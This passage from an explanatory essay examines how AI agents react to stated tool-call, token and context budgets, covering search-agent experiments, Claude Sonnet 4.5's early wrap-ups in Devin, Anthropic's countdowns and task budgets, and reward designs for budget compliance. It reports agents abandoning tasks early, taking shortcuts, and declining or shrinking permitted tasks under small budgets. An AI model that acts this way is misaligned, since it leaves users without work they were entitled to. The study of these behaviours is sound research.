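| Cap | Fixed, baseline | Fixed, with tracker | Calls, baseline | Calls, with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 | 45.7 |
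| 60 | 53.2% | not reported | 50.7 | not reported |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 | 55.1 |

At a cap of 50, both agents used nearly all their calls, but the one with the tracker fixed 50% more problems. Most likely, many baseline runs ended before the agent had finished a fix, while the agent with the tracker could see how many calls remained and finished in time. The smaller gain at a cap of 70 fits this explanation, since fewer runs would have hit that limit. The tracker has less room to help in this way on search questions because most baseline runs finish well short of a cap of 100.

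### Information mixed with instruction

The tracker gives the agent a count of its remaining tool calls and a plan for using them. The prompt recommends searching broadly when the budget is high and narrowly when it is low. Liu and colleagues give examples of both. With a high budget, the agent reasoned that it had plenty left and widened its search, and with a low one it wrote a few precise queries. They present this behavior as adaptation to the budget, but the examples would look much the same if the agent were simply following the prompt's recommendations.

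The agent with the tracker also read more pages relative to its searches, at 12.9 per 100 searches versus 9.6 for the baseline with a cap of 100. The prompt encourages page visits at almost every budget level, so this could also come from the advice. If so, the agent followed it loosely, since with a full budget the advice allows two or three pages for every three to five searches.

For many of the questions with a cap of 100, the count may hardly have mattered. The advice doesn't change until the agent has used more than 30 searches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 without the tracker. Unless the tracker made it search far more, the usual run would have had the same advice throughout. A fixed instruction to search broadly and send several queries at once might have produced much of the same gain.

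An agent with a cap of 10 tool calls needs the count to know which advice applies. After four queries it has 60% of its budget left, and after three more it has 30%. Because the prompt contains the schedule of advice, we can't tell from the result whether the agent would have paced itself from the count alone.

A test with simulated customers comes closer to changing only the number shown to the agent. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 114 shop-service tasks under a single cap on all its calls. The baseline completed 59.0% of tasks and averaged 6.59 calls at caps of both 30 and 50. With the tracker, the agent completed 61.4% of tasks with 6.66 calls at a cap of 30, and 63.2% with 6.82 calls at a cap of 50. The share of tasks it completed on all four attempts rose from 28.9% to 36.0%. The average conversation left more than three quarters of the budget unused at either cap, so if the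 advice used the same levels as before, most runs would have received the same advice with a different number. But the gain on all four attempts is about eight tasks, and the agent's calls barely changed, so chance could explain it.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues adapted budget forcing to tool calls. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, the harness added a message that it still had tool budget and should look at more sources, without giving a count. The baseline agent's accuracy rose, then levelled off once the agent kept declining to search. The agent with the tracker reached a higher accuracy, so the tracker's advantage came from more than knowing that some budget remained. However, the added message too combined information about the budget with an instruction to search more.

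The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, all leave the tracker in place, so they don't separate the effect of the count from that of the advice. A direct test would compare the full prompt with one version that had only the count and another that had only the advice. Giving the agent a false count would show how closely it follows the number.

Nor could these experiments detect a goal with an internal deadline, since none of the agent's choices has effects after the run.

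### How BATS spends what is left

The larger system, BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), adds a plan to the tracker. The agent sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, such as a profession, that can produce candidates, and narrow ones that can check a candidate. It begins with the broad clues and keeps a checklist of what it has tried and how much of the budget each attempt used.

When the agent proposes an answer, BATS prompts the model to check it against every requirement in the question. If the answer meets them all, the model declares success. If a few requirements remain unconfirmed, but the line of search looks sound and there is enough budget to finish it, the model continues. It changes direction when the plan has reached a dead end, when its searches keep failing, or when too little budget remains to pursue the plan. The model judges for itself whether the remaining budget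 is enough, as BATS sets no formula for this.

In the full version, BATS saves an answer that passes the check and starts another attempt, continuing until it reaches one of the caps. A model then chooses among the saved answers. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that stops at the first answer to pass the check. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, with a cap of 100, the parts add up as follows.

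| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.6% |
| Tracker, without planning or checking | 14.6% |
| Tracker, planning and checking, stops at first success | 18.7% |
| Full BATS, continues until a cap runs out | 24.6% |

Moving from the baseline to the tracker accounts for 2 of the 12 points. Nearly half comes from the last step, in which the harness, rather than the model, decides to keep starting new attempts. Liu and colleagues credit this to the way the checks guide each retry, and having several answers to choose from should also help.

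The version that stops at the first success gives better evidence that the agent adjusts to its budget. On the Chinese questions, the agent made more searches and page visits as the cap rose from 3 to 200, and its accuracy rose from 29.8% to 37.4%. The baseline never exceeded 30.7%. Here too, the agent had the tracker's advice, and the checking prompt told it to take the budget into account.

### A count given and a count to calculate

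*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were told how many searches they could make but were given no plan for using them. The models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, deciding before each answer whether to search the web. A single $10,000 budget covered all 500 subjects, and the researchers varied the search limit by changing the price of a search.

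Both versions of the prompt gave the price of a search, the total budget, the number of questions, how many the model had answered and how many searches it had made. One version also gave the number of searches remaining. For example, with a budget of $10,000 and a price of $50 per search, a model that had made 60 searches would have spent $3,000 and could afford 140 more. The other version left the model to calculate the 140 itself.

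The harness let models keep searching past the limit. If the budget was 200 searches, Wu and colleagues counted every search a model made but gave it credit only for the first 200, even if the later ones were more important.

With the remaining number in the prompt, most models searched less as the price rose but still exceeded the budget. Results for the six open models varied:

| Model | With the remaining count stated |
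|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Kept closest to the budget |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Next closest |
| Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-IT | Often over budget, even at prices above $50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Responded only weakly to the price |

When the models had to work out the count for themselves, all of them failed to keep their searches under control.

The two prompts contained equivalent information, and neither included advice on pacing the searches. The count alone can therefore make some difference, a possibility that Liu and colleagues' experiments leave open. The difference is modest, and it depends on the prompt stating the result of a simple calculation. This fits a rather narrow form of the instructed-constraint explanation, because the models responded to a stated number but didn't reliably work out the limit from the facts that determined it.

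Gemma may have failed for reasons other than ignoring the budget. The response format that Wu and colleagues print for Gemma puts the decision to search before the reasons, so Gemma had to decide before it could write out any calculation. The task also differs from a normal agent run because each question came in a fresh prompt and the model had to ration searches across hundreds of questions it hadn't seen.

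Some of the apparent adherence may also reflect how little the models search anyway. With no mention of cost, GPT-OSS-120B searched on 30% of the questions, or about 150 times, so the budget would require it to search less only if each search cost more than about $66. Qwen3-30B-A3B searched on 56% without a budget, which lowers that threshold to about $36. Qwen's closer adherence is therefore stronger evidence that it used the count.

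Besides staying within a limit, an agent has to choose which searches to make. Wu and colleagues compared each model's choices with the searches that would have improved its answers most, and found little agreement. Under the tightest budgets, some models could identify the most useful search, but their choices got worse as the budget grew. Most models also gained slightly less from searching when the prompt mentioned cost than when it didn't.

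### Leaving the budget to the program

Both groups found that models are poor at tracking their own usage, and Liu and colleagues write that models often underestimate it. Wu and colleagues responded by having a program, rather than the model, decide which questions get a search. They trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model could answer a question unaided, and the program gave the available searches to the questions with the greatest predicted need. With searches allowed on 40% of the questions, this raised Gemma's factual accuracy from 0.67 to 0.71 and Qwen3-30B-IT's from 0.74 to 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1.

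In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) criticise BATS for relying on a prompt to make the model regulate itself. Their system keeps several partial attempts at a question and has the model score each one for progress. A program then chooses which attempt to extend. The chance of choosing an attempt with value *V* is proportional to *V*<sup>1/*r*</sup>, where *r* is the fraction of calls or tokens left, whichever is smaller.

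Suppose one attempt has a value of 0.8 and another 0.4. The program picks the better one 67% of the time with the full budget left, 80% with half left, and 94% with a quarter left. The search starts broad and narrows as the budget runs out, much as the tracker's advice recommends. Li and colleagues report that, on four sets of questions that each require several facts, this system beat ordinary repeated attempts that had four times the budget. The shift would happen even if the model never read its budget, though someone who saw only the calls might conclude that the model had become more careful near its limit.

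## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the end of its context window

In September 2025, Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, was adapting Devin to a new Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled. The problem went away when Cognition switched on a window five times as large and used only the first fifth of it. This came close to giving the agent a false count of what it had left, which none of the search experiments did.

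### The countdown that Anthropic adds

The context window holds the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, every message and tool result, and everything the model writes. If Sonnet 4.5 fills the window partway through a response, the response stops there.

Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes what Claude was told about this limit in October 2025. At the start of a conversation, the model received the size of its window: 200,000 tokens as standard, 500,000 for enterprise users of Anthropic's chat service, and 1 million for customers testing a longer window. After each tool call, it received an update, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. Anthropic calls this context awareness. Developers don't write or enable these messages. Anthropic says its servers add them, and the total goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede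 the conversation.

The messages contain only numbers, with no instruction to save tokens, hurry or finish. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, gave their search agents a tracker that came with advice for each level of the budget. If Claude's behaviour changes as the number falls, the change has to come from training or from the model's own reasoning about it. Anthropic writes that Claude "is natively trained to use this context precisely", so that it persists until the very end of a task. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude 4.5* adds that the updates help "prevent premature task abandonment". Neither guide explains what the training rewarded.

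Updates on the remaining token count come only after tool calls. An agent that reasons for a long time between calls has to estimate how many tokens it has used since the last update, and models are bad at counting their own tokens.

By October 2026, Anthropic listed four models that receive the countdown: Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. It also listed models that don't, among them Opus 4.7 and every later Opus model, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are on neither list.

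### What Cognition saw

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the model as the first the company had seen respond to its own context window. As the window filled, the agent began to summarise its progress unprompted and made fixes more decisively to finish the task. Some of this is useful when an agent really is about to run out of space. But the model also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the end of the window, even if it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety", a term others have since adopted. The term describes behaviour and leaves open whether anything inside a model resembles desperation during a long coding session.

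The agent also ran many tool calls in parallel early in its context window, such as reading several files at once, and became more cautious near the limit. Cognition took this as a sign that the model had learned in training roughly how much text its tool calls would return. Parallel calls also use up the window faster, so the agent became cautious sooner.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes to itself in files, and did so more as it neared the end of its context window. It also wrote longer summaries when the window was shorter, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. The notes weren't very good. They could paraphrase the task and leave out important details, and Cognition's agent Devin performed worse when Cognition relied on them instead of its own system for summarising old context.

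Writing notes for later use involves the same kind of trade-off as the machine's last step, since the notes use up tokens in the current window and are mostly useful after it ends. An agent that gave no weight to anything after the end of its window would have little reason to write them, especially in its last few thousand tokens. But the notes are only weak evidence that the model doesn't treat the end of its window as that kind of deadline. Some of them were for the user, training may have made note-taking a habit, and the notes would still be worth writing if the deadline were the end of the whole job.

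All of this comes from one customer's experience with one product. Cognition doesn't report how many runs it looked at, how often the agent stopped early, or how much of the context window was left when it did. It reports that the new Devin was twice as fast and scored 12% higher on its internal tests, but those figures compare the whole rebuilt system with the old one. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) repeated the observations in *Fortune* a week later without further testing.

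### Reminders, and a window five times too large

Cognition first used prompts to try to stop the agent from wrapping up early. A prompt at the start of the conversation wasn't enough, so the company also had to add a reminder at the end.

This is hard to explain if the agent only follows its instructions. Nobody had told it to finish early, and Cognition had told it not to, "pretty aggressively" by its own description. The instruction may have had little effect because it was too far back. If the countdown was present, an update arrived after every tool call, right next to the text the model was about to write, while the opening instruction might be 100,000 tokens earlier. A reminder at the end would be closer to that text, so it might offset the countdown better. Training may also have linked a low number to finishing so strongly that a single instruction couldn't override it.

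Cognition got better results by enabling the test version of the 1-million-token window but capping actual use at 200,000 tokens. It reported that the model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts or the drop in performance.

According to the documentation, the countdown gave a total of 1 million tokens when the larger window was on. With use limited to 200,000 tokens, the remaining figure would never have fallen below 800,000.

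| Tokens in use | Stated remainder, 200,000-token window | Stated remainder, 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 150,000 (75%) | 950,000 (95%) |
| 150,000 | 50,000 (25%) | 850,000 (85%) |
| 190,000 | 10,000 (5%) | 810,000 (81%) |

The agent could still use the same amount of text as before, and only the stated limit had changed. If Sonnet 4.5 had learned to wrap up after about 150,000 tokens regardless of the stated limit, it should have done so under the larger window too. So a learned default length, at least one measured in tokens used, doesn't explain the early finishes well.

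The model may instead have learned a habit of finishing when it is told that little context remains, perhaps because training cut runs off at the end of the window and gave no reward for unfinished work. Its behaviour would then depend on the stated number, as with an instructed constraint, even though the number comes with no instruction. Cognition's trick doesn't show whether the model has this habit or reads the number and sensibly concludes that it should hurry.

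It is also unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 responded to the number of tokens left or the percentage left, because the larger window raised both. An agent that had used 850,000 tokens of a million-token window would have 150,000 left, which is a comfortable amount in a 200,000-token window but only 15% of the larger one. Sonnet 4.5's behavior at that point would distinguish the two explanations, but Cognition's cap kept Devin from reaching it.

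Anthropic charged twice the ordinary price for input and 1.5 times for output on requests above 200,000 tokens, so Cognition's cap let it avoid the higher prices. Only customers in a high usage tier or with custom limits could use the larger window. Anthropic has since deprecated Sonnet 4.5 and lists it with only a 200,000-token window, so it would now be hard for anyone else to check the result.

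### Precise estimates that were wrong

Cognition also noticed that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left", and that its wrong estimates were very precise. This is puzzling because, if Anthropic's servers were giving the model the exact figure after every tool call, it only had to copy that figure.

The simplest explanation would be that Cognition's set-up lacked the countdown. Cognition never mentions the countdown messages, and it writes as if the model were aware of its context window without being told. Its account appeared in the week of the model's release, so the company must have done much of its testing on an early version, which may not have come with the countdown. Without those messages, the model would have had to guess how many tokens it had left. Its guesses could still be precise, because a language model can write "43,120 tokens" as easily as "about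 40,000".

But then the larger window shouldn't have helped, because developers turn it on with a header, a request setting that Anthropic's servers read but the model doesn't see. The only documented way for that setting to affect the model's behavior is through the stated total. Anthropic could conceivably have served long-context requests with a differently configured model that happened to behave better, but there is no evidence of this.

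If the countdown was present, the errors need some other source. Several are possible:

- The model may have made its estimates between updates, after long stretches of reasoning, and overestimated how much it had written since the last one.
- Devin has its own system for compacting old context. A remaining figure that the agent had written down before a compaction would be exact, out of date, and too low.
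- The service removed the model's earlier reasoning from the window as a conversation went on, which freed up space. Anthropic's guide doesn't explain whether the countdown gave those tokens back.

This is a guess, but the second fits the description best because it would make the estimates both precise and consistently low. Cognition doesn't give an example of an estimate next to the true figure, or say where in a run the estimates appeared.

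Nobody outside the two companies can know whether the messages were there. Because the larger window worked, they probably were, or the model got the same information in some other form. A log of one full request from Cognition's tests would show whether the messages were included.

### Why summarising the context was not enough

Within weeks, Anthropic described the same behaviour in its October 2025 prompting guidance, which said that Claude "may sometimes naturally try to wrap up work" as it approaches the context limit. To counter this, Anthropic provided a sample prompt for developers whose harness shortens the context automatically. The prompt tells Claude that it can continue indefinitely from where it left off and must never stop a task early because of its token budget.

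The prompt combines information with an instruction, much as the search agents' tracker did. The information alone should be enough for an agent that hurries because it mistakes the end of its context window for the end of the task. An agent that hurries out of a habit learned in training might also need the instruction, perhaps twice, as Cognition found. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of the effects of the information and the instruction.

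In a later engineering post, Anthropic defines context anxiety as models' tendency to wrap up prematurely as they approach "what they believe is their context limit". Anthropic also compares two ways to keep an agent working past the end of its window. Compaction summarises the earlier part of the conversation in place, and the same agent carries on with a shorter history. A context reset clears the window and starts a new agent, which reads a structured handoff with the state of the work and the next steps.

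With Sonnet 4.5, the behaviour was strong enough that "compaction alone wasn't sufficient" for good performance on long tasks. Resets worked, but they made the harness more complicated, used extra tokens and time, and depended on the handoff containing everything the next agent would need.

Anthropic says that compaction preserves continuity but "doesn't give the agent a clean slate", so the anxiety can persist. This describes the difference without really explaining it. Compaction frees up space, so the reported remaining space should increase, and an agent that responded only to that number should become less anxious. The anxiety might persist because the summary carries over traces of the old state, such as a plan to finish soon or a remark that space was short. The agent could also have spent much of each cycle close to the limit, because harnesses usually compact only when the window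 is nearly full.

Anthropic's earlier harness reset the context and also divided the work into smaller jobs. One agent split the product specification into a list of tasks, and a coding agent then built one feature at a time before handing over. A session that covers a single feature may end well before its context window fills. If so, some of the improvement came from the smaller jobs rather than the resets. Anthropic doesn't report testing resets with large jobs or compaction with small ones.

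### What changed with Opus 4.5

Anthropic has described the change twice. Its engineering post on harness design reports that Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior on its own", and that the engineer could therefore drop the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the company ran the same harness on Opus 4.5, "the behavior was gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". Only the first description leaves room for occasional early finishes. Neither post reports how often either model finished early.

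A larger context window can't explain why the early finishes stopped with Opus 4.5, because its window was 200,000 tokens, the same as Sonnet 4.5's standard one. The harness did change in the first account. It had separate agents for planning, building and testing, and the builder still worked on one feature at a time, but in one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work by feature, and the builder worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program, so the early finishes didn't return when the job got bigger.

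It is hard to establish whether Opus 4.5 received a countdown at all. In a December 2025 guide, Anthropic listed it among six models with context awareness, including Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic's page on context windows has never matched that list. In October 2025 the page named only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, leaving out the three older models on the December list. The June 2026 copy added Sonnet 4.6 but still left out every Opus model. The December guide also lists the same six models as supporting two other features, so someone may have reused the list.

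If Opus 4.5 saw the same countdown as Sonnet 4.5 and kept working, then training had changed what a model does when few tokens remain. If Opus 4.5 had no countdown, the behaviour may have disappeared because the model was no longer told how many tokens remained, as the instructed-constraint explanation predicts. An experimenter could check by adding an imitation countdown to Opus 4.5's prompt, but Anthropic's posts describe no such test.

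### Later models

Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 still receive the countdown, but their context windows hold 1 million tokens. After 200,000 tokens, an agent using either model is told that 800,000 remain, as Devin was under Cognition's workaround. Even if these models respond to a low count as Sonnet 4.5 did, most runs will end before the count gets low.

The late-2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still includes the sample prompt and the warning that Claude might wrap up its work near the context limit. The warning appears under the models that have the countdown. Because the guide gives no figures by model, the warning could describe current models or be left over from Sonnet 4.5.

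The newer models get no countdown unless a developer asks for one. Anthropic hasn't explained why it dropped the automatic messages, but *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's guide to a June 2026 model, offers a hint. It advises developers to avoid showing the model counts of its remaining tokens. If the harness has to show them, the developer should tell the model that it has ample context left and shouldn't stop or suggest a new session because of context limits. If the summary is accurate, a visible count could still lead a model several generations after Sonnet 4.5 to stop work early.

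An early finish in a long run isn't by itself a sign of budget sensitivity, because agents can also stop early for reasons unrelated to a count. The same summary reports that Fable 5, deep in a long session, occasionally stops after stating what it will do next, without doing it. Anthropic's prompting guide lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" as a known trait of Haiku 5.5, which receives no automatic countdown.

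Cognition later had a very different experience with Fable 5. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, a member of the Cognition team describes asking the model to keep working until he woke up, and finding that it had made real progress for eight hours. This is a single anecdote from marketing material, and it can't show what made the difference. Fable 5 was stronger than Sonnet 4.5, its context window was five times larger, it had no automatic countdown, and its user had told it not to stop.

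### Task budgets

Starting with Opus 4.7, developers can set a task budget, which gives Claude a countdown from a limit they choose. Task budgets differ from context awareness in most ways relevant here.

| | Context awareness | Task budget |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the total | Nobody: it's the size of the window | The developer, at 20,000 tokens or more |
| When the figure updates | After each tool call | Throughout, as the model writes and reads |
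| What happens at zero | The window is full and the response stops | Nothing automatic: Claude may continue |
| Which models | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos 5 and later |

No model appears in both columns, so researchers can't use the two built-in features to compare an enforced limit with an unenforced one on the same model.

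In the security audit described earlier, which has a budget of 100,000 tokens, the countdown is at about 95,000 after the first tool call, 88,200 after the second and 81,000 after the final report. The developer's program resends the whole conversation with each request, but each piece of text reduces the countdown only once.

Anthropic writes that Claude uses the countdown to pace itself and to "finish gracefully", for example by summarising its findings before the budget runs out. Claude also reasons less as the budget gets low. The service shows the countdown only to the model, so developers have to reconstruct it by adding up the tokens, and researchers have no direct record of the numbers the agent received.

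Since June 2026, Anthropic has extended the feature from four models to more than a dozen and clarified that any user message without tool results starts a new budget. For now, the countdown still includes the earlier conversation for as long as it stays in the context. If an agent uses nearly all of its 100,000 tokens and stops, and the user replies "Continue," the agent nominally gets a full new budget, but the countdown would already be close to zero.

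### When the stated remainder is wrong

Developers can also make the countdown wrong by mistake. If their own program replaces the old conversation with a summary, Anthropic's servers can no longer calculate how many tokens the agent has used. The developer can then send the remaining budget. For example, if the total is 128,000 tokens and the agent used 45,000 on text that the program has since removed, the correct figure is 83,000.

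If a developer subtracts the old text from the figure sent with every request but also resends the full conversation, the servers subtract that text a second time. In the security audit, this error would grow as follows.

| After request | Correct countdown | Countdown with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 88,200 | 83,200 |
| 3 | 81,000 | 69,200 |

In a longer run, the countdown would reach zero when the agent had spent only about half its budget. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that this makes Claude "wrap up earlier than the budget actually allows", and in its more recent guide it still tells developers not to reduce the figure on each request.

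This is close to the test that the search experiments lacked, because only the countdown is wrong. The task, the amount of work done and the limit that would actually cut off a response are all unchanged. Claude finishes according to the countdown, which it wouldn't do if it were following a learned default length. The warning also suggests that Claude doesn't check the countdown against the conversation, although everything it has written and read is still there.

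The evidence is a note in a manual, with no account of how Anthropic found the problem, how many runs it affected or how early they ended. Like any test with a false countdown, it also can't distinguish an obedient agent from one whose goal has a deadline. The opposite error would be worth testing too. If a developer compacts the conversation and forgets to send a figure, the countdown goes back to the full total, and an agent that follows it should work past its real allowance. Anthropic doesn't describe what happens in that case.

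### Budgets too small for the task

The second warning concerns a budget that is correct but far too small. Anthropic's example is a coding task that would take several hours, given the minimum budget of 20,000 tokens. Claude may then decline the task, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic calls this "refusal-like behavior" and advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for other causes.

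Unlike an agent that finishes early, an agent that refuses at the start hasn't used anything up yet, so it can't be reacting to a low remaining budget or to the length of its own work. It has to compare the budget with some estimate of what the task needs. Claude seems to make a rougher version of the judgement that rules out building the machine with only five steps left. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, went over budget when Han and colleagues gave it 10 tokens.

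Declining the job is odd in one respect, because it treats an advisory budget as a hard limit. Claude could have worked past 20,000 tokens and finished. An obedient agent might reason that a user who has just set a budget would rather have no work than work at several times the price, and it may well be right. But the user may also have picked the number carelessly, which is presumably why Anthropic suggests first running a sample of tasks with no budget and starting from the usage of the 1% that use the most tokens.

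## Training agents to keep to a stated budget

Anthropic hasn't published what Claude's training rewarded, so nobody outside the company can say why Claude follows a countdown. Lamb and colleagues ran their budget experiments on much smaller models, but they published the budget messages, reward formulas and training settings. Their agents all read the same messages and differed only in how training treated runs that went over budget.

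### How the budget enters the task

Each episode starts with a task and a total budget, *B*<sub>0</sub>, which the program picks at random without regard to the task. The opening prompt states the total. After every step, the harness adds a line with the amount that remains:

*b*<sub>t+1</sub> = *b*<sub>t</sub> − κ(*a*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *b*<sub>t</sub> is the budget left at step *t*, *a*<sub>t</sub> is everything the model writes in that step, and κ is the cost of that output. With a step budget, the cost is always 1. With a token budget, it is the number of tokens the model generates, including its reasoning. The third kind of budget counts API calls, which are requests that the agent's code sends to an app. If an agent has 18 calls left and makes 3 in one step, the next message shows that 15 remain. If the agent overspends, the message shows zero remaining and the amount overspent.

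The idea of giving an agent its remaining budget as an input is older than language-model agents. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Leurent and colleagues (2019) studied policies, or rules for choosing actions, that take a budget as an input, so that one policy can act differently under different budgets. In the version for language models, the agent chooses based on the task, the history of the run, the remaining budget and the total budget.

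Including the total budget as well as the remainder helps when the reward measures an overspend as a fraction of the budget, because two extra steps then lower the reward more on a budget of 10 than on a budget of 29. If the reward instead drops to zero at the limit, an agent can plan from the remainder alone.

Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent whose time limit never changes needs to know only the elapsed time. Here the limit varies between episodes, so the agent can count its steps from the transcript but has to read the limit to know how many it may take. Training with random budgets therefore encourages the agent to use the stated limit, as L1's random token targets did.

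### Two environments and two measures

Lamb and colleagues trained the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. Most of the experiments use AppWorld, where the agent carries out requests by writing Python code that calls simulated apps, such as music and payment apps. Each block of code is one step. The other environment, BabyAI, is a grid in which the agent sees only the 7-by-7 area in front of it and has to reach or move objects.

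In both environments, an agent can use fewer steps by doing more in each step. A block of code can make several API calls, and a BabyAI step can contain several moves. But an agent that combines moves in BabyAI can't look around between them, and one unrecognised move wastes the whole step.

The researchers trained a separate agent for each environment and type of budget. For AppWorld, they based the training budgets on how much a model trained only on task success used. The 9B model's step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. About 1% of the runs by the model trained only on task success took 10 steps or fewer, about half took 22 or fewer, and about 90% took 29 or fewer.

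The first measure is success within budget, the share of runs that complete the task before the budget runs out. The second is natural compliance, the share of runs that end within budget when the budget is not enforced. It counts failed runs too, so an agent that always gave up at once would score perfectly. In AppWorld, the harness let runs continue to 40 steps for the 9B model and 50 for the 4B model, so an agent with a stated budget of 10 steps could run well past it.

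Both measures rise with the budget even for an agent that never reads it, because more of its runs happen to finish within a larger budget. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that an agent is sensitive to its budget. Better evidence comes from comparing how much of the budgeted resource the agent uses, and how it approaches the task, at each stated budget.

### What an overspend costs

If an agent with a budget of 10 steps solves the task in 15, Gate gives the run a reward of 0 and Gate-Neg gives it −1. Lamb and colleagues took the −1 penalty from the training of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

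Sigmoid-Gate lowers the reward smoothly. Its formula simplifies to

*r* = *s* − tanh(*o*)

where *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *o* is the overspend as a fraction of the budget, or zero if there was none. The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1 and flattens as it goes. Five steps over a budget of 10 makes *o* equal to 0.5, so the reward is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54.

Dual combines a penalty for the size of the overspend with a price for overspending at all:

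*r* = *s* − 0.5 × min(*o*, 1) − Λ

The penalty Λ applies only to runs that exceed their budget, and training learns a separate penalty for each budget. It starts at zero, rises while more than 5% of runs at that budget go over, falls when fewer do, and can't exceed 0.5. If 45% of the 9B model's runs at a budget of 10 went over, one update would raise the penalty there by 0.024, even if the agent rarely went over at a budget of 29. With a penalty of 0.3, the 15-step success receives a reward of 1 − 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.45.

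| Run with a budget of 10 steps | Gate | Gate-Neg | Sigmoid-Gate | Dual, Λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 9 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success in 12 steps | 0 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Success in 15 steps | 0 | −1 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Failure in 9 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure in 15 steps | 0 | −1 | −0.46 | −0.55 |

The differences between these rewards matter because training runs the same task eight times with the same budget and compares each run's reward with the average of the eight. Early in training, when the budget is tight, all eight runs may fail and exceed it. Gate then gives all eight a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. A penalty for exceeding the budget has the same weakness on its own, since it lowers all eight rewards equally. Dual's other penalty still ranks a failure after 12 steps above a failure after 18, so the model has some signal to learn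 from.

### Success against compliance

Lamb and colleagues compared ten budget-dependent rewards in eight settings, which combine two model sizes with three kinds of AppWorld budget and one kind of BabyAI budget. They measured how far each reward's success rate fell below the best one at each budget, and they call the average shortfall mean regret. The second column below shows how often each reward had the best result at a budget.

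| Reward | Mean regret, in percentage points | Best at a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% |
| Trunc, which ends each training run at the budget | 7.56 | 6.6% |

Gate-Neg generally produced the highest natural compliance but somewhat reduced success. The researchers suggest that its agents became hesitant near the limit, which its penalty for overrunning could explain. Suppose an agent can stop with the task unfinished, for a reward of 0, or make one more attempt that will either succeed in time or overrun. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected reward under Gate-Neg is *p* − (1 − *p*), so the agent should try only when *p* is above one half. Under Gate, an overrun earns the same reward as a failure, so any chance of success justifies the attempt.

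The ranking near the top is uncertain because most comparisons rest on a single training run per reward. When the researchers repeated the training twice with Sigmoid-Gate, success rates differed by a few points. With a linear penalty adapted from one called DAPO, they differed by about ten points at intermediate budgets. Dual leads Gate by only 0.41 points, so someone who wants a budget-aware agent could reasonably start with Gate, which is much simpler.

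### The same messages without a penalty

Lamb and colleagues trained one model on task success alone, using the same method and prompts as for the others. Its behavior shows what the budget messages do when keeping to the budget makes no difference in training. The prompt for step budgets instructed it to solve the task "while staying strictly within your allocated step budget" and to combine API calls that don't depend on each other, since a whole block of code counts as one step.

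This model used about the same number of steps and tokens at every stated budget, and its usage varied mainly with the difficulty of the task. Agents trained with budget penalties generally used more steps and tokens as the stated budget rose, most clearly on hard tasks.

The control also did not follow the advice about combining calls. The researchers counted the API calls each 9B agent made per step in runs that finished within the budget.

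| Training reward | Budget of 10 | Budget of 15 | Budget of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success alone | About 1 | 1.03 | About 1 |
| Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual | About 1.9 | 1.63 to 1.76 | About 1.5 to 1.6 |

An agent that makes 1.9 calls per step can fit 19 calls into ten steps, while the control fits about 10. In one run, with two steps left of a budget of 15, an agent trained with Sigmoid-Gate wrote, "I can batch multiple delete calls in one step," and did so.

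At a budget of 15, the untrained model made 1.45 calls a step, well above the control's 1.03, so training on task success alone seems to have removed a habit that would have saved steps. A likely reason is that the AppWorld prompt also tells agents to write "small chunks of code" and make sure everything works before any irreversible change. Small chunks are the safer way to finish a task when extra steps carry no penalty, but larger blocks become worth the risk once the reward penalizes overspending. The reward probably determined whether the agents followed this instruction or the one to stay within budget.

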